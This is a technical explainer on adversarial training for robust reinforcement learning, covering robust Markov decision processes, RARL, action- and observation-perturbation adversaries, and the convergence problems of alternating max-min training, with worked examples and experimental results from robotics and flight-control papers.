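# Adversarial training for robust reinforcement learning and the Wasserstein-constrained methods

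## What it means for a policy to be robust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Roboticists use it to produce controllers for walking machines, usually training them in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. Training produces a policy, a rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network. A robust policy keeps performing well when conditions differ from those of its training. One way to get such a policy is adversarial training, in which an opponent chooses disturbances that lower the agent's reward while it learns.

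Friction is a simple example of the problem. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies in simulation to make a four-legged robot follow joystick commands. One policy trained with the friction coefficient between feet and floor fixed at 1.0, and the other with it varying between 0.6 and 1.0. The two were hard to tell apart on real carpet. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell while walking forward in three of ten trials under the fixed-friction policy and in none of ten under the other. It slipped under both when walking backward. Ten trials per policy is weak evidence, because if the two were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen under the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten.

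Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found a larger effect on a two-legged robot with point feet, whose policy had trained at friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. The robot completed about 54% of its ten-second walking segments in a simulator with the coefficient at 0.25, and it failed every trial on real ground coated with oil. Friction is easier to isolate in simulation, because a real robot on oil differs from its simulator in many ways at once. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to a high score and found that the score dropped when they lowered only the friction.

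### The decision problem and its score

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes for finitely many states and actions. At each time step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). For the quadruped of Naik and colleagues, an action is a set of twelve target joint angles. The reward increases as the robot matches the commanded velocity and decreases with slips, falls and high motor torque. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Those probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), are called the dynamics, or transition kernel. Friction, mass and motor strength affect the problem through these probabilities.

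The return adds up the rewards of a run, with later ones counting for less:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over random outcomes, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at each step.

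The return depends on both the policy and the dynamics, but ordinary training varies only the policy. Engineers fix a reference simulator, the nominal model P₀, and search for the policy π with the highest return R(π, P₀). That objective does not include the friction of wet vinyl, so a robot can follow the optimal policy for P₀ and still fall on a wet vinyl floor. More training in the same simulator may not help.

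### Where an adversary can intervene

An adversary can exploit three points where an agent's interaction with its environment can go wrong. It can alter what the agent observes, as when a biased sensor reports a state near the true state s. The agent then chooses its action for the reported state, while the environment evolves from s. The adversary can also alter how actions are executed, so that the agent chooses a but its joints execute something weaker or slightly different. Finally, it can alter how the environment responds by replacing P₀ with other dynamics. A perturbation set contains the substitute observations or actions available to the adversary, and an uncertainty set contains the substitute dynamics. The size of either set is called its radius.

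These channels overlap. Disturbing an action is equivalent to changing the dynamics, because the world now responds to action *a* as it used to respond to a different action. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) go further and treat errors in the simulator as extra forces. Their example is a walker that trains on carpet and must then cope with ice. They point out that higher friction than expected acts like an additional push at the contact points against the direction of motion, so an adversary that can only push may still prepare the agent for a floor with different friction. Altered observations are harder to treat as changed dynamics. The world behaves as before, but the agent has lost information, because one sensor reading may now correspond to several true states.

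Adversarial training is still a single-agent problem, although it is formulated as a zero-sum game in which the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. The adversary, often called "Nature" in the literature, represents what the designer does not know, and it exists only during training or testing. In deployment there is one robot with one policy, and the hazards it meets, such as a wet floor, have no aims. Designers may give the adversary powers that no real opponent would have, such as changing a friction coefficient in the middle of a stride. These powers need a limit because, as Pinto and colleagues note, a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn.

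### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single nominal model with an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics. The agent's objective becomes

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

The max-min objective selects the policy whose worst result across the dynamics in U is highest. A simple uncertainty set contains all dynamics whose transition probabilities lie within ε of their nominal values. If the nominal chance of slipping on some step is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, the adversary can raise it to at most 0.15. With ε = 0, the set contains only the nominal model and the objective is the ordinary one.

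A designer who has data from the real system can use them to set the radius. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use an observed history of the process to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%, and then optimise the worst case over that region. The worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return, with the same 95% confidence. If there is no such history, as with a robot that will be used on an unknown floor, the designer has to choose the radius by judgment.

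The order of moves matters. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the dynamics knowing that policy. When the dynamics are unknown but fixed, part of being robust is learning what they are, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action is which, so U has two members. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. Among policies that ignore the past, the best is to toss a coin every time, which gives a return of about 2.37 for γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, observe where the action leads, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. Its return is about 4.29, against 4.74 for an agent that knew the dynamics from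 the start.

### Roots in control theory and operations research

Control engineers had studied this problem for about two decades before it reached reinforcement learning. In H-infinity control, a disturbance w acts on a machine, an error z measures how far the machine strays from where it should be, and the gain is the largest ratio of the size of z to the size of w that any disturbance can produce. The designer looks for a controller that keeps the gain below some bound η. A modelling error can be treated the same way, because the gap between the real machine and its model acts on the model as an unknown disturbance. Such a disturbance is usually correlated over time, so treating it as random noise can mislead, which is why the designer plans for the worst case. By the small-gain theorem, if the gain is at most η, the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose gain is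 below 1/η.

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 with a journal version in 2005, turned this into a learning method. Their agent maximises, and a "disturber" minimises, the long-run sum of

r + η² |w|²

The second term penalizes the disturber for the size of its disturbance. The disturbance can be any size, but the disturber gains only if it lowers the agent's reward by more than the penalty. This is a softer limit than an uncertainty set with a fixed boundary. A controller trained this way to swing up a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01 still succeeded when these were changed to 3 kg and 0.3, while a standard controller, trained without a disturber, failed. This test covered only one pendulum and one altered setting, but in a simplified linear version of the task, the learned solution also matched the analytic H-infinity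 solution.

The robust Markov decision process itself came from operations research, where the worry was statistical. Planners estimate transition probabilities from limited records, and the best plan for the estimates can be a poor plan for the truth. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, whose work appeared in journals in 2005, showed how to compute the worst case efficiently. Iyengar's condition for this is rectangularity: every pair of state and action has its own set U(s, a) of next-state distributions, and the adversary's choice for one pair does not restrict its choice anywhere else. The long game then splits into single steps. Write V(s) for the best worst-case return from state s. It satisfies

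V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] ]

where p is the distribution of s′. The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator. It is the usual one-step update of reinforcement learning with the expected next value replaced by its worst case, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to the robust value. Nilim and El Ghaoui limited each distribution by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate, a standard statistical measure of how far two distributions differ, and found the worst-case computing cost to be the same as without robustness. WR²L and WRAAC, two methods of 2019 and 2020, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which takes account of how far probability mass has to move.

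Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger than many real uncertainties warrant. A uniform floor has the same friction coefficient at every step, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst friction for each step, such as ice under the left foot and rubber under the right. In Grand-Clément's example, an adversary that can set the outcome of each action separately sends both to the bad state, so every policy returns zero, whereas a policy with memory returns 4.29 against an adversary without that freedom. Iyengar warns that such an adversary is not always an appropriate model.

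### What a worst-case objective costs

Suppose an agent has two plans and the world is either the nominal model or one bad alternative.

| | Nominal model | Bad model | Average with weight 0.75 on nominal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Plan B | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |

Nominal training picks A because its return under the nominal model is 10, compared with 8 for B. Averaging over both models, with weight 0.75 on the nominal one, also picks A. The max-min objective picks B because its worst-case return is 6, compared with 2 for A. All three use the same four returns but apply different criteria for a good plan.

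Plan B scores 2 lower than the alternative under the nominal model and 4 higher under the bad model, so it is better on average only if the bad model has a probability above one third. The max-min objective ignores that probability. Maximizing it selects B even if the bad model has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, which is sensible for a robot that must never fall but wasteful if the robot can get up again.

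The worst-case objective also ignores every model in the set except the worst one. If we add a third model in which both plans return 0, their worst cases are equal and the objective no longer distinguishes A from B, although B is still far better in the bad model. Stanton and colleagues face the same problem when they score finished policies. If the test conditions include some in which every method fails, all methods get the same worst-case score, so they report the area under the curve of return against friction or mass.

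Robustness has reduced performance in experiments too. In Morimoto and Doya's pendulum test, the standard controller needed fewer swings than the robust one as long as weight and friction stayed at their training values. Dai and colleagues found a more drastic effect without any adversary when they trained a policy across random simulators with friction from 0.05 to 1.5 and payloads up to 20 kg. The robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept it stable but counted as failure because the task required upright walking. Another policy, trained over the same range but able to infer the conditions from recent sensor readings, completed about 95% of the low-friction segments, so part of the loss occurred because the first policy lacked information about the floor.

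Training for robustness does not always seem to reduce performance in the nominal model. Pinto and colleagues compared the best policies from adversarial and ordinary training in the undisturbed simulator. The adversarially trained policies scored clearly higher on two of the five tasks: 5,444 against 5,093 for a simulated cheetah, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker. By definition, no policy can beat the nominal optimum in the nominal model, so ordinary training must have stopped short of that optimum, and the adversary helped the search find a better policy.

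## Training against an adversary that disturbs forces and actions

Pinto and colleagues introduced Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) in 2017. It trains a simulated robot while a second neural network applies disturbing forces to it. This training is meant to also prepare the agent for a different mass or floor. RARL extended Morimoto and Doya's idea of a disturber to larger networks and harder tasks.

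### How RARL works

At each time step the agent and the adversary both observe the state. The agent chooses its action, usually a set of joint torques, and the adversary chooses a force. The simulator applies both and returns the next state and a reward r. The agent receives r and the adversary receives −r. With μ for the agent's policy and ν for the adversary's, the max-min objective becomes

max over μ of [ min over ν of E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] ]

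The adversary pushes on the robot but does not control its motors. Pinto and colleagues chose the points where it may push, using what they knew about each robot's weak spots, and capped the force. The adversary pushes the one-legged hopper's foot, both feet of the two-legged walker, and the torso and both feet of the "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner. On an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, it pushes the middle of the pole.

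The agent and the adversary take turns training. First the adversary's network stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of runs against it and updates its own network to raise the reward, repeating this several times. Then the agent's network stays fixed while the adversary does the same to lower the reward, and the cycle starts again. During its own turn, each player can treat the other as part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train either one. Pinto and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. They kept the adversary learning throughout because an agent facing a fixed opponent could memorise its behaviour.

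### The 2017 experiments

The tests ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator still the usual test bed for this kind of work. The five tasks used the four robots above and a three-link swimmer. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starts with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, which had no adversary.

Averaged over the 50 starts, RARL scored higher than TRPO in the undisturbed simulator on every task except the pendulum, where the two were level. RARL's best policy beat TRPO's best only on the half-cheetah and the walker. It scored slightly lower on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614). Part of RARL's higher average therefore seems to come from fewer bad runs, and its scores on the hopper did vary noticeably less between runs.

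The mass and friction tests measure robustness more directly. Pinto and colleagues trained all policies at the standard values, such as a torso mass of 3.53 for the hopper and 6.36 for the half-cheetah, and then tested them at other values. RARL's average reward fell less than TRPO's when either mass or friction changed, and the TRPO policies lost much of their reward under changed friction. When both varied together on the hopper and the half-cheetah, RARL earned more reward for most combinations. The results were published as curves and heat maps, without a table of scores.

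The RARL policies trained only against pushes, never with a changed mass or floor friction, so in these tasks robustness to pushes carried over to those changes. One possible reason is that the adversary learned to push against gravity while the hopper's foot was on the ground, which reduces the foot's grip much as a slippery floor would. But the TRPO policies trained with no disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned adversary was necessary or whether random pushes of the same size would have worked as well.

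### Learned against random disturbances: a fixed-wing aircraft

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) later made the missing comparison between adversarial and random changes in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. They trained controllers to fly a small uncrewed aeroplane along figure-eight paths in simulated wind. For one group, an adversary shifted the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, rather than pushing the aircraft directly. The limits on how large these shifts could be and how fast they could change came from flight data. A second group trained with random shifts under the same limits.

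Marquis and colleagues trained four controllers of each kind for 100 rounds and four for 500, then flew each one 1,000 times. The test disturbances came from a different adversary, trained against a conventional model-based controller, so none of the tested controllers had trained against it.

| Training | Rounds | Mean path error | Average of each flight's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
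| Random shifts | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 500 rounds, each of the four adversarially trained controllers beat all four others on both measures. If the two kinds of training were equally good, this result would occur on a given measure about one time in 70. After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers were the worst of all, probably because they had not yet learned to fly when the adversary began to interfere. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same slowdown in a driving task and first trained their agent without an adversary.

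Another controller, trained against the adversary for 1,000 rounds, had a mean error of 2.77 m under adversarial disturbances, compared with 5.96 m for the model-based controller. All the tests were in simulation, and the test disturbances were new but of the same type the adversary had used in training. The study supports training with a learned adversary rather than random noise to handle aerodynamic errors, but it did not test other kinds of change.

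### Replacing actions and altering them

RARL needs a simulator that can apply forces at chosen points on the robot. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) removes that requirement by letting the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. It defines two versions of this interference, each with a strength α between 0 and 1.

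In the probabilistic action-robust process (PR-MDP), the agent's action goes through unchanged with probability 1 − α. With probability α the adversary's action replaces it entirely. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a sudden shove. In the noisy action-robust process (NR-MDP), every action becomes a blend:

executed action = (1 − α) · (agent's action) + α · (adversary's action)

This resembles a steady force, such as the extra pull on a robot that is heavier than its model.

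The PR-MDP and the NR-MDP call for different policies. Suppose there is one step, actions lie between −1 and 1, the reward is the square of the executed action, and α is 0.5. In the PR-MDP the adversary's best replacement is 0, so an agent that plays 1 earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. No other policy does better. In the NR-MDP an agent that always plays the same action earns nothing, because the adversary plays the negative of that action and the blend is 0. If the agent instead chooses between 1 and −1 by tossing a coin, the adversary's best choice is 0, because it knows the policy but not the outcome of the toss. The executed action is then 0.5 or −0.5, and the agent earns 0.25.

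Tessler and colleagues prove that every PR-MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, while some NR-MDPs do not. A designer who deploys a deterministic controller in an NR-MDP may therefore be giving up part of the worst-case return.

The PR-MDP is also a robust Markov decision process of the kind Iyengar studied, with a rectangular uncertainty set. When the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α, the next-state distribution becomes a mixture that gives weight 1 − α to the agent's intended action and α to the adversary's, and the reward is mixed in the same way. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this uncertainty set is closely related to sets based on total variation distance, which measures how much probability two distributions assign differently. The replacement moves at most α of the probability,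 but the moved part can land on any state that some action can reach, however far away.

The PR-MDP can be solved by alternating between the two players. Each round finds the agent's best policy against a fixed adversary, then improves the adversary by one step of lookahead. With finitely many states and exact calculation, each round provably multiplies the distance from the max-min value by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 rounds. The proof relies on only one player's action being executed at each step, which makes the adversary's most harmful action independent of the agent's choice at that step. In the NR-MDP the two actions are combined, so this independence no longer holds.

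The guarantee no longer applies with neural networks, and the evidence is experimental. Tessler and colleagues report that their policies withstand abrupt pushes and changes of mass in MuJoCo tasks, and also perform better when there is no disturbance. They interpret this improvement as regularisation, because the interference keeps the network from fitting the training simulator too closely.

### Adversaries that read the agent's network

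A designer who trains both the agent and the adversary can let the adversary act on information that would not affect any outside force. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman let the adversary observe the agent's intended action and the activations in the last hidden layer of its network. In a simulated football game, adversaries that observed these activations played as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary ones did after 50 million.

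Casper and colleagues then trained half-cheetah and hopper agents against white-box adversaries. In each episode, one of three adversaries, chosen at random, altered the agent's actions. For comparison, they trained some agents against three ordinary adversaries and others alone. They tested all the agents without an adversary at 64 combinations of mass and friction, with mass ranging from 0.2 to 1.2 times the standard value and friction from 0.2 to 2 times. The agents trained against white-box adversaries performed best on average. In the standard simulator the three groups performed similarly, though on the half-cheetah the agents trained alone seemed slightly ahead.

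Casper and colleagues trained 40 agents of each kind and kept the 20 with the best final performance. Their averages therefore cover runs that went well and leave out most failures of adversarial training.

### Does alternating training find the max-min policy?

Pinto and colleagues repeat the alternating updates "until convergence" and offer no proof that convergence happens. A game with one number per player is enough to show the difficulty. Let the return be

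f(θ, φ) = θφ

where the agent sets θ to raise f and the adversary sets φ to lower it. If θ is anything but 0, the adversary can push the return down without limit, so the max-min choice is θ = 0. Suppose both players follow their gradients at the same moment with steps of size 0.1:

θ ← θ + 0.1φ  φ ← φ − 0.1θ

The squared distance from the solution (0, 0) becomes (θ + 0.1φ)² + (φ − 0.1θ)² = 1.01 (θ² + φ²). Each step multiplies it by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance itself has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it.

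RARL updates the agent and adversary in turn, which helps a little. If each adversary update uses the new θ, the pair (θ, φ) moves around a fixed ellipse, returning near its starting point about every 63 rounds without getting closer to the solution. Longer turns make the swings more abrupt. If both numbers are confined to the range from −1 to 1 and each player trains to completion, the agent settles on θ = 1 against φ = 1, the adversary switches to φ = −1, the agent moves to θ = −1, the adversary returns to φ = 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The agent's final policy therefore depends on when training stops.

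A second kind of failure arises when the adversary pays a penalty for large disturbances, as in Morimoto and Doya's method. Take a single step with cost

q(x + u + w)² − c·w²

The agent picks u to make the cost small and the adversary picks w to make it large. Write y = x + u. If c is greater than q, the worst disturbance is w = qy/(c − q), and the resulting cost is qcy²/(c − q). With q = 1 and c = 2 that is 2y². With c = 1.1 it is already 11y². Once c falls below q, every increase in w eventually adds more to the first term than the penalty takes away, and the worst-case cost is infinite whatever the agent does. (At c = q it is infinite unless y is exactly 0.)

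Both failures appear in Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They studied RARL on linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the state, the control and the disturbance, and costs are squares. One of their examples has a single state x that evolves as

x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with cost x² + u² − 2.0736w² at each step

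If the agent uses u = kx and the adversary uses w = −ℓx, each step multiplies the state x by 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The solution of the game is k ≈ 5.50 and ℓ ≈ 0.88.

With k = 4.6 and no adversary, the multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. If k stays fixed while the adversary trains, the adversary's gain ℓ rises until, at about 2.47, the multiplier reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable. The exact counterpart of the condition c > q is that the penalty weight, 2.0736, must exceed 0.15²·P, where P is the worst-case long-run cost of starting at x = 1. Unlike q, P depends on k, so the agent's policy determines whether the adversary's problem has a finite answer, and at k = 4.6 it has none.

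Training can still fail from a better starting point. At k = 6.6 the condition holds, since P is about 54 and 0.15²·P is about 1.2. The adversary's best reply is ℓ ≈ −2.56. If that reply is held fixed while the agent trains, the adversary's penalty is so large that the combined cost per step is u² − 12.6x², and the agent can lower its cost by letting the state grow. As k falls, the long-run cost drops from 54 to about 12 at k = 5, turns negative by k = 3.5, and falls toward minus infinity near k = 2.92, where the system becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues computed exact gradients and used steps as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so noisy data and large updates cannot explain the failure.

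A NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. This is a fair limit on the paper's positive results, but a weaker defence of alternating training, because a method that fails on one of the simplest problems in control has no general guarantee on harder ones. RARL's cap on forces rules out an infinite disturbance, but a milder form of the problem remains. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, so the agent keeps falling over during training.

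### Letting the adversary answer first

Zhang and colleagues fix the problem in their example by changing the training schedule. The adversary trains to completion after each small step of the agent, and the agent must start from a policy that satisfies the stability condition. They give a method for finding such a policy. They prove that the condition then holds throughout training and that the agent reaches the optimal policy. The proof covers only linear-quadratic systems, and solving the adversary's problem at every step takes a lot of computation.

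Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build the adversary's answer into the agent's gradient. In a Stackelberg game a leader commits first and a follower responds, which matches the order of the max-min objective. The leader's update uses the total derivative

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ) · ∂f/∂φ

where φ* is the follower's best response to θ. To see the effect, add a small penalty to the earlier game, f = θφ + φ²/2, so that the adversary's best response is φ* = −θ. The ordinary gradient for the agent is φ, which points wherever the adversary happens to be. The total derivative is φ − (θ + φ) = −θ, which points straight at the solution.

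Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's objective, so that making the task impossible no longer pays. Their adversary maximises

α · (−agent's return) + (1 − α) · (best return any policy could get in this environment)

Suppose every policy gets a return of 0 in one environment, while in a second the current agent gets 2 and a perfect agent would get 10. With α = 1, the adversary chooses the first environment. With α = 0.5, it scores 0 in the first and 4 in the second, so it chooses the second, where the agent can learn. A third agent, the "oracle", is trained alongside the other two and estimates the best possible return.

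Huang and colleagues tested this on a car merging onto a motorway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. Within about 20 rounds, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With the new objective and the Stackelberg update, the agent learned to cross quickly to the far lane, and it scored higher across unseen levels of aggressiveness. In a moon-landing game with delayed controls, α = 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious. When they kept the new objective and changed only the update rule, training was steadier with the Stackelberg update than with the two alternatives, so the gain does not come from the objective alone. The tests used five random starts on small problems. The update also needs a matrix of second derivatives, which has 25 million entries for a network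 with 5,000 parameters.

### Several adversaries, noisy updates and a search

In the bounded version of the θφ game, an agent that faced φ = 1 and φ = −1 equally often would gain nothing from an extreme θ. Training against a population of adversaries follows the same reasoning, because one adversary can still exploit a weakness that another has stopped exploiting. Casper and colleagues used three adversaries in both of their adversarial groups, so their results do not show how much the number of adversaries contributed.

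Langevin methods pursue a related aim by adding random noise to each gradient step, so that the updates sample from a range of good policies for each player instead of searching for one best pair. The only comparison considered here comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which froze each agent after training and then trained a fresh adversary against it. A Langevin method named MixedNE-LD scored below plain RARL on all four tasks. However, MixedNE-LD had trained with an adversary that acted through the agent's own controls, while RARL's adversary applied outside forces, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

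| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

(Mean return and standard deviation over five random starts.)

Wang and colleagues replace the adversary network with a search procedure that looks for traffic situations in which the agent breaks a stated rule, such as never hitting the car in front. The agent then trains on those situations. On automatic braking and cruise control, they report fewer violations than with a neural-network adversary or with no adversary. The approach suits tasks where someone can write down what counts as failure.

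### Risk sensitivity and critic consistency

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, builds on QARL, an earlier method that varies the adversary's strength during training. The first of RACER's two changes gives the adversary less reason to attack a robot that is already about to fall. A designer lists warning signs, such as a walker's torso dropping below a height of 1.2, and the adversary loses reward while they are present. On the walking task, an adversary that eased off in risky states led to higher returns than one that ignored risk, and one that attacked harder in those states made training collapse.

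RACER's second change is to the critics, the networks that estimate future reward. The underlying algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. If the critics disagree widely, this leads to underestimation instead. For example, if they give estimates of 100 and 60 for a state worth 80, the agent learns from 60. RACER adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two estimates, divided by their typical size and multiplied by a weight λ.

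RACER has the highest mean on every task in the table, but the margins are small for five random starts. Its lead over QARL on the walker is about one and a half standard errors, and on the hopper the spread between runs is far larger than the lead. The case for the critic penalty is weaker still. Both critics already train towards the same target, and by the published formulas the penalty at the recommended λ of 0.0001 adds less than a ten-thousandth to that pull for estimates of 1 or more. Compared with no penalty, a λ of 0.0001 scored higher on all four tasks and a λ of 0.001 scored lower on all four, which looks more like chance variation between runs than a real optimum. The restraint on the adversary in risky states is better supported than the critic penalty, and it addresses the same problem that Zhai and colleagues described, an adversary that learns too fast for the agent to stand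 up.

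## Training against altered observations

RARL's adversary pushes the robot but leaves its sensors accurate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the usual formal model of an adversary that alters the sensor readings instead.

### The state-adversarial decision process

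An SA-MDP adds a perturbation set B(s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary shows the agent a substitute ŝ from B(s) in place of the true state s. The agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ), but the next state is drawn from P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state. In most experiments, B(s) contains every reading in which no sensor value differs from its true value by more than a radius ε, after rescaling all sensors to a comparable range.

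Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem. It sees the true state s, its action is the reading ŝ, and its reward is −r. The agent and the world together act as its environment, with transition probabilities

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

These depend only on s and ŝ, so the adversary gains nothing from remembering the past. The value of the policy under the strongest adversary satisfies

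V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

and repeating this update from any starting guess converges to it. An attacker can therefore train with any reinforcement learning algorithm, without seeing inside the agent's network.

The agent's problem is harder. When a fixed adversary alters its readings, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process. It must infer the state, and its best policy generally depends on the whole history of readings and actions. With a fixed RARL adversary, the agent still sees the true state, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

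### A cart with a swapped sensor

Suppose a cart sits at either +0.05 or −0.05 on a short track. It must push left at +0.05 and right at −0.05. A correct push earns 1 and moves the cart to the other position, while a wrong push sends it off the track and ends the run. With an accurate sensor and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the cart can earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If the sensor can be off by up to 0.1, the adversary can report −0.05 when the cart is at +0.05, and +0.05 when it is at −0.05. The rule that was perfect with accurate readings now earns no reward, because the adversary swaps the first reading and the cart leaves the track.

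A memoryless policy chooses each push from the current reading alone. Let x be its chance of pushing left after reading +0.05, and y its chance of pushing left after reading −0.05. The adversary reports whichever position is worse for the agent, so the chance of a correct push is min(x, y) at +0.05 and 1 − max(x, y) at −0.05. These add up to 1 − |x − y|, which reaches its maximum of 1 when x = y, so the agent does best by ignoring the sensor.

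If the agent gets a single push, pushing left always succeeds at +0.05 and always fails at −0.05. Pushing right does the opposite, and choosing by coin toss succeeds half the time at either position. So no memoryless policy is best from both positions, and every deterministic policy does worse than the coin toss at one of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove with a three-state counterexample that both can happen in an SA-MDP, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

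A designer who knows how often the cart starts in each position can still pick the policy that does best on average. If 80% of starts are at +0.05, always pushing left succeeds on 80% of first pushes. The conflict does not arise in some SA-MDPs. Korkmaz reports in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that an optimal robust Bellman operator exists under added assumptions. The cart example must violate at least one of those assumptions.

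### What memory can recover

Over a longer run, an agent that tosses a coin before every push has a return of V = 0.5 (1 + 0.9V), or about 0.91. No memoryless policy can get more than about 1.09 from either position. As in Grand-Clément's example, an agent with memory needs to toss the coin only once. If the run continues, the first push was correct, so the agent can infer the cart's previous and current positions. It can then alternate left and right without using the sensor, and its return is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

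Memory cannot improve the first push, because the agent has no earlier information about where the cart is. It also helps less if the cart moves unpredictably. Suppose one correct push in ten earns its reward but fails to move the cart across, and the agent cannot detect the failure. Even from a known start, each later push is then correct only 90% of the time, and the return drops from 10 to about 5.3.

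Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give a similar demonstration on a grid with one goal and several traps. Their agent used an exact optimal policy and no neural network, yet an adversary that could shift its reported position by one cell repeatedly led it into a trap. A planning program then computed a policy with only eight memory states against the same adversary, and this policy collected nearly the full reward. The adversary did not adapt, so the example does not show how the policy would perform against a new adversary trained to beat it.

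### Penalising changes of action

The simplest defence is to train the agent on attacked readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small. When they attacked half of the training steps, their hopper learned almost nothing, scoring 174 in an undisturbed test compared with 3,168 for an ordinary PPO agent.

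Their own method, SA-PPO, trains on true readings and adds a penalty for a policy that acts differently on nearby ones. The motivation is a bound on the return an adversary can take away:

max over s of [ V(s) without adversary − V(s) with adversary ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

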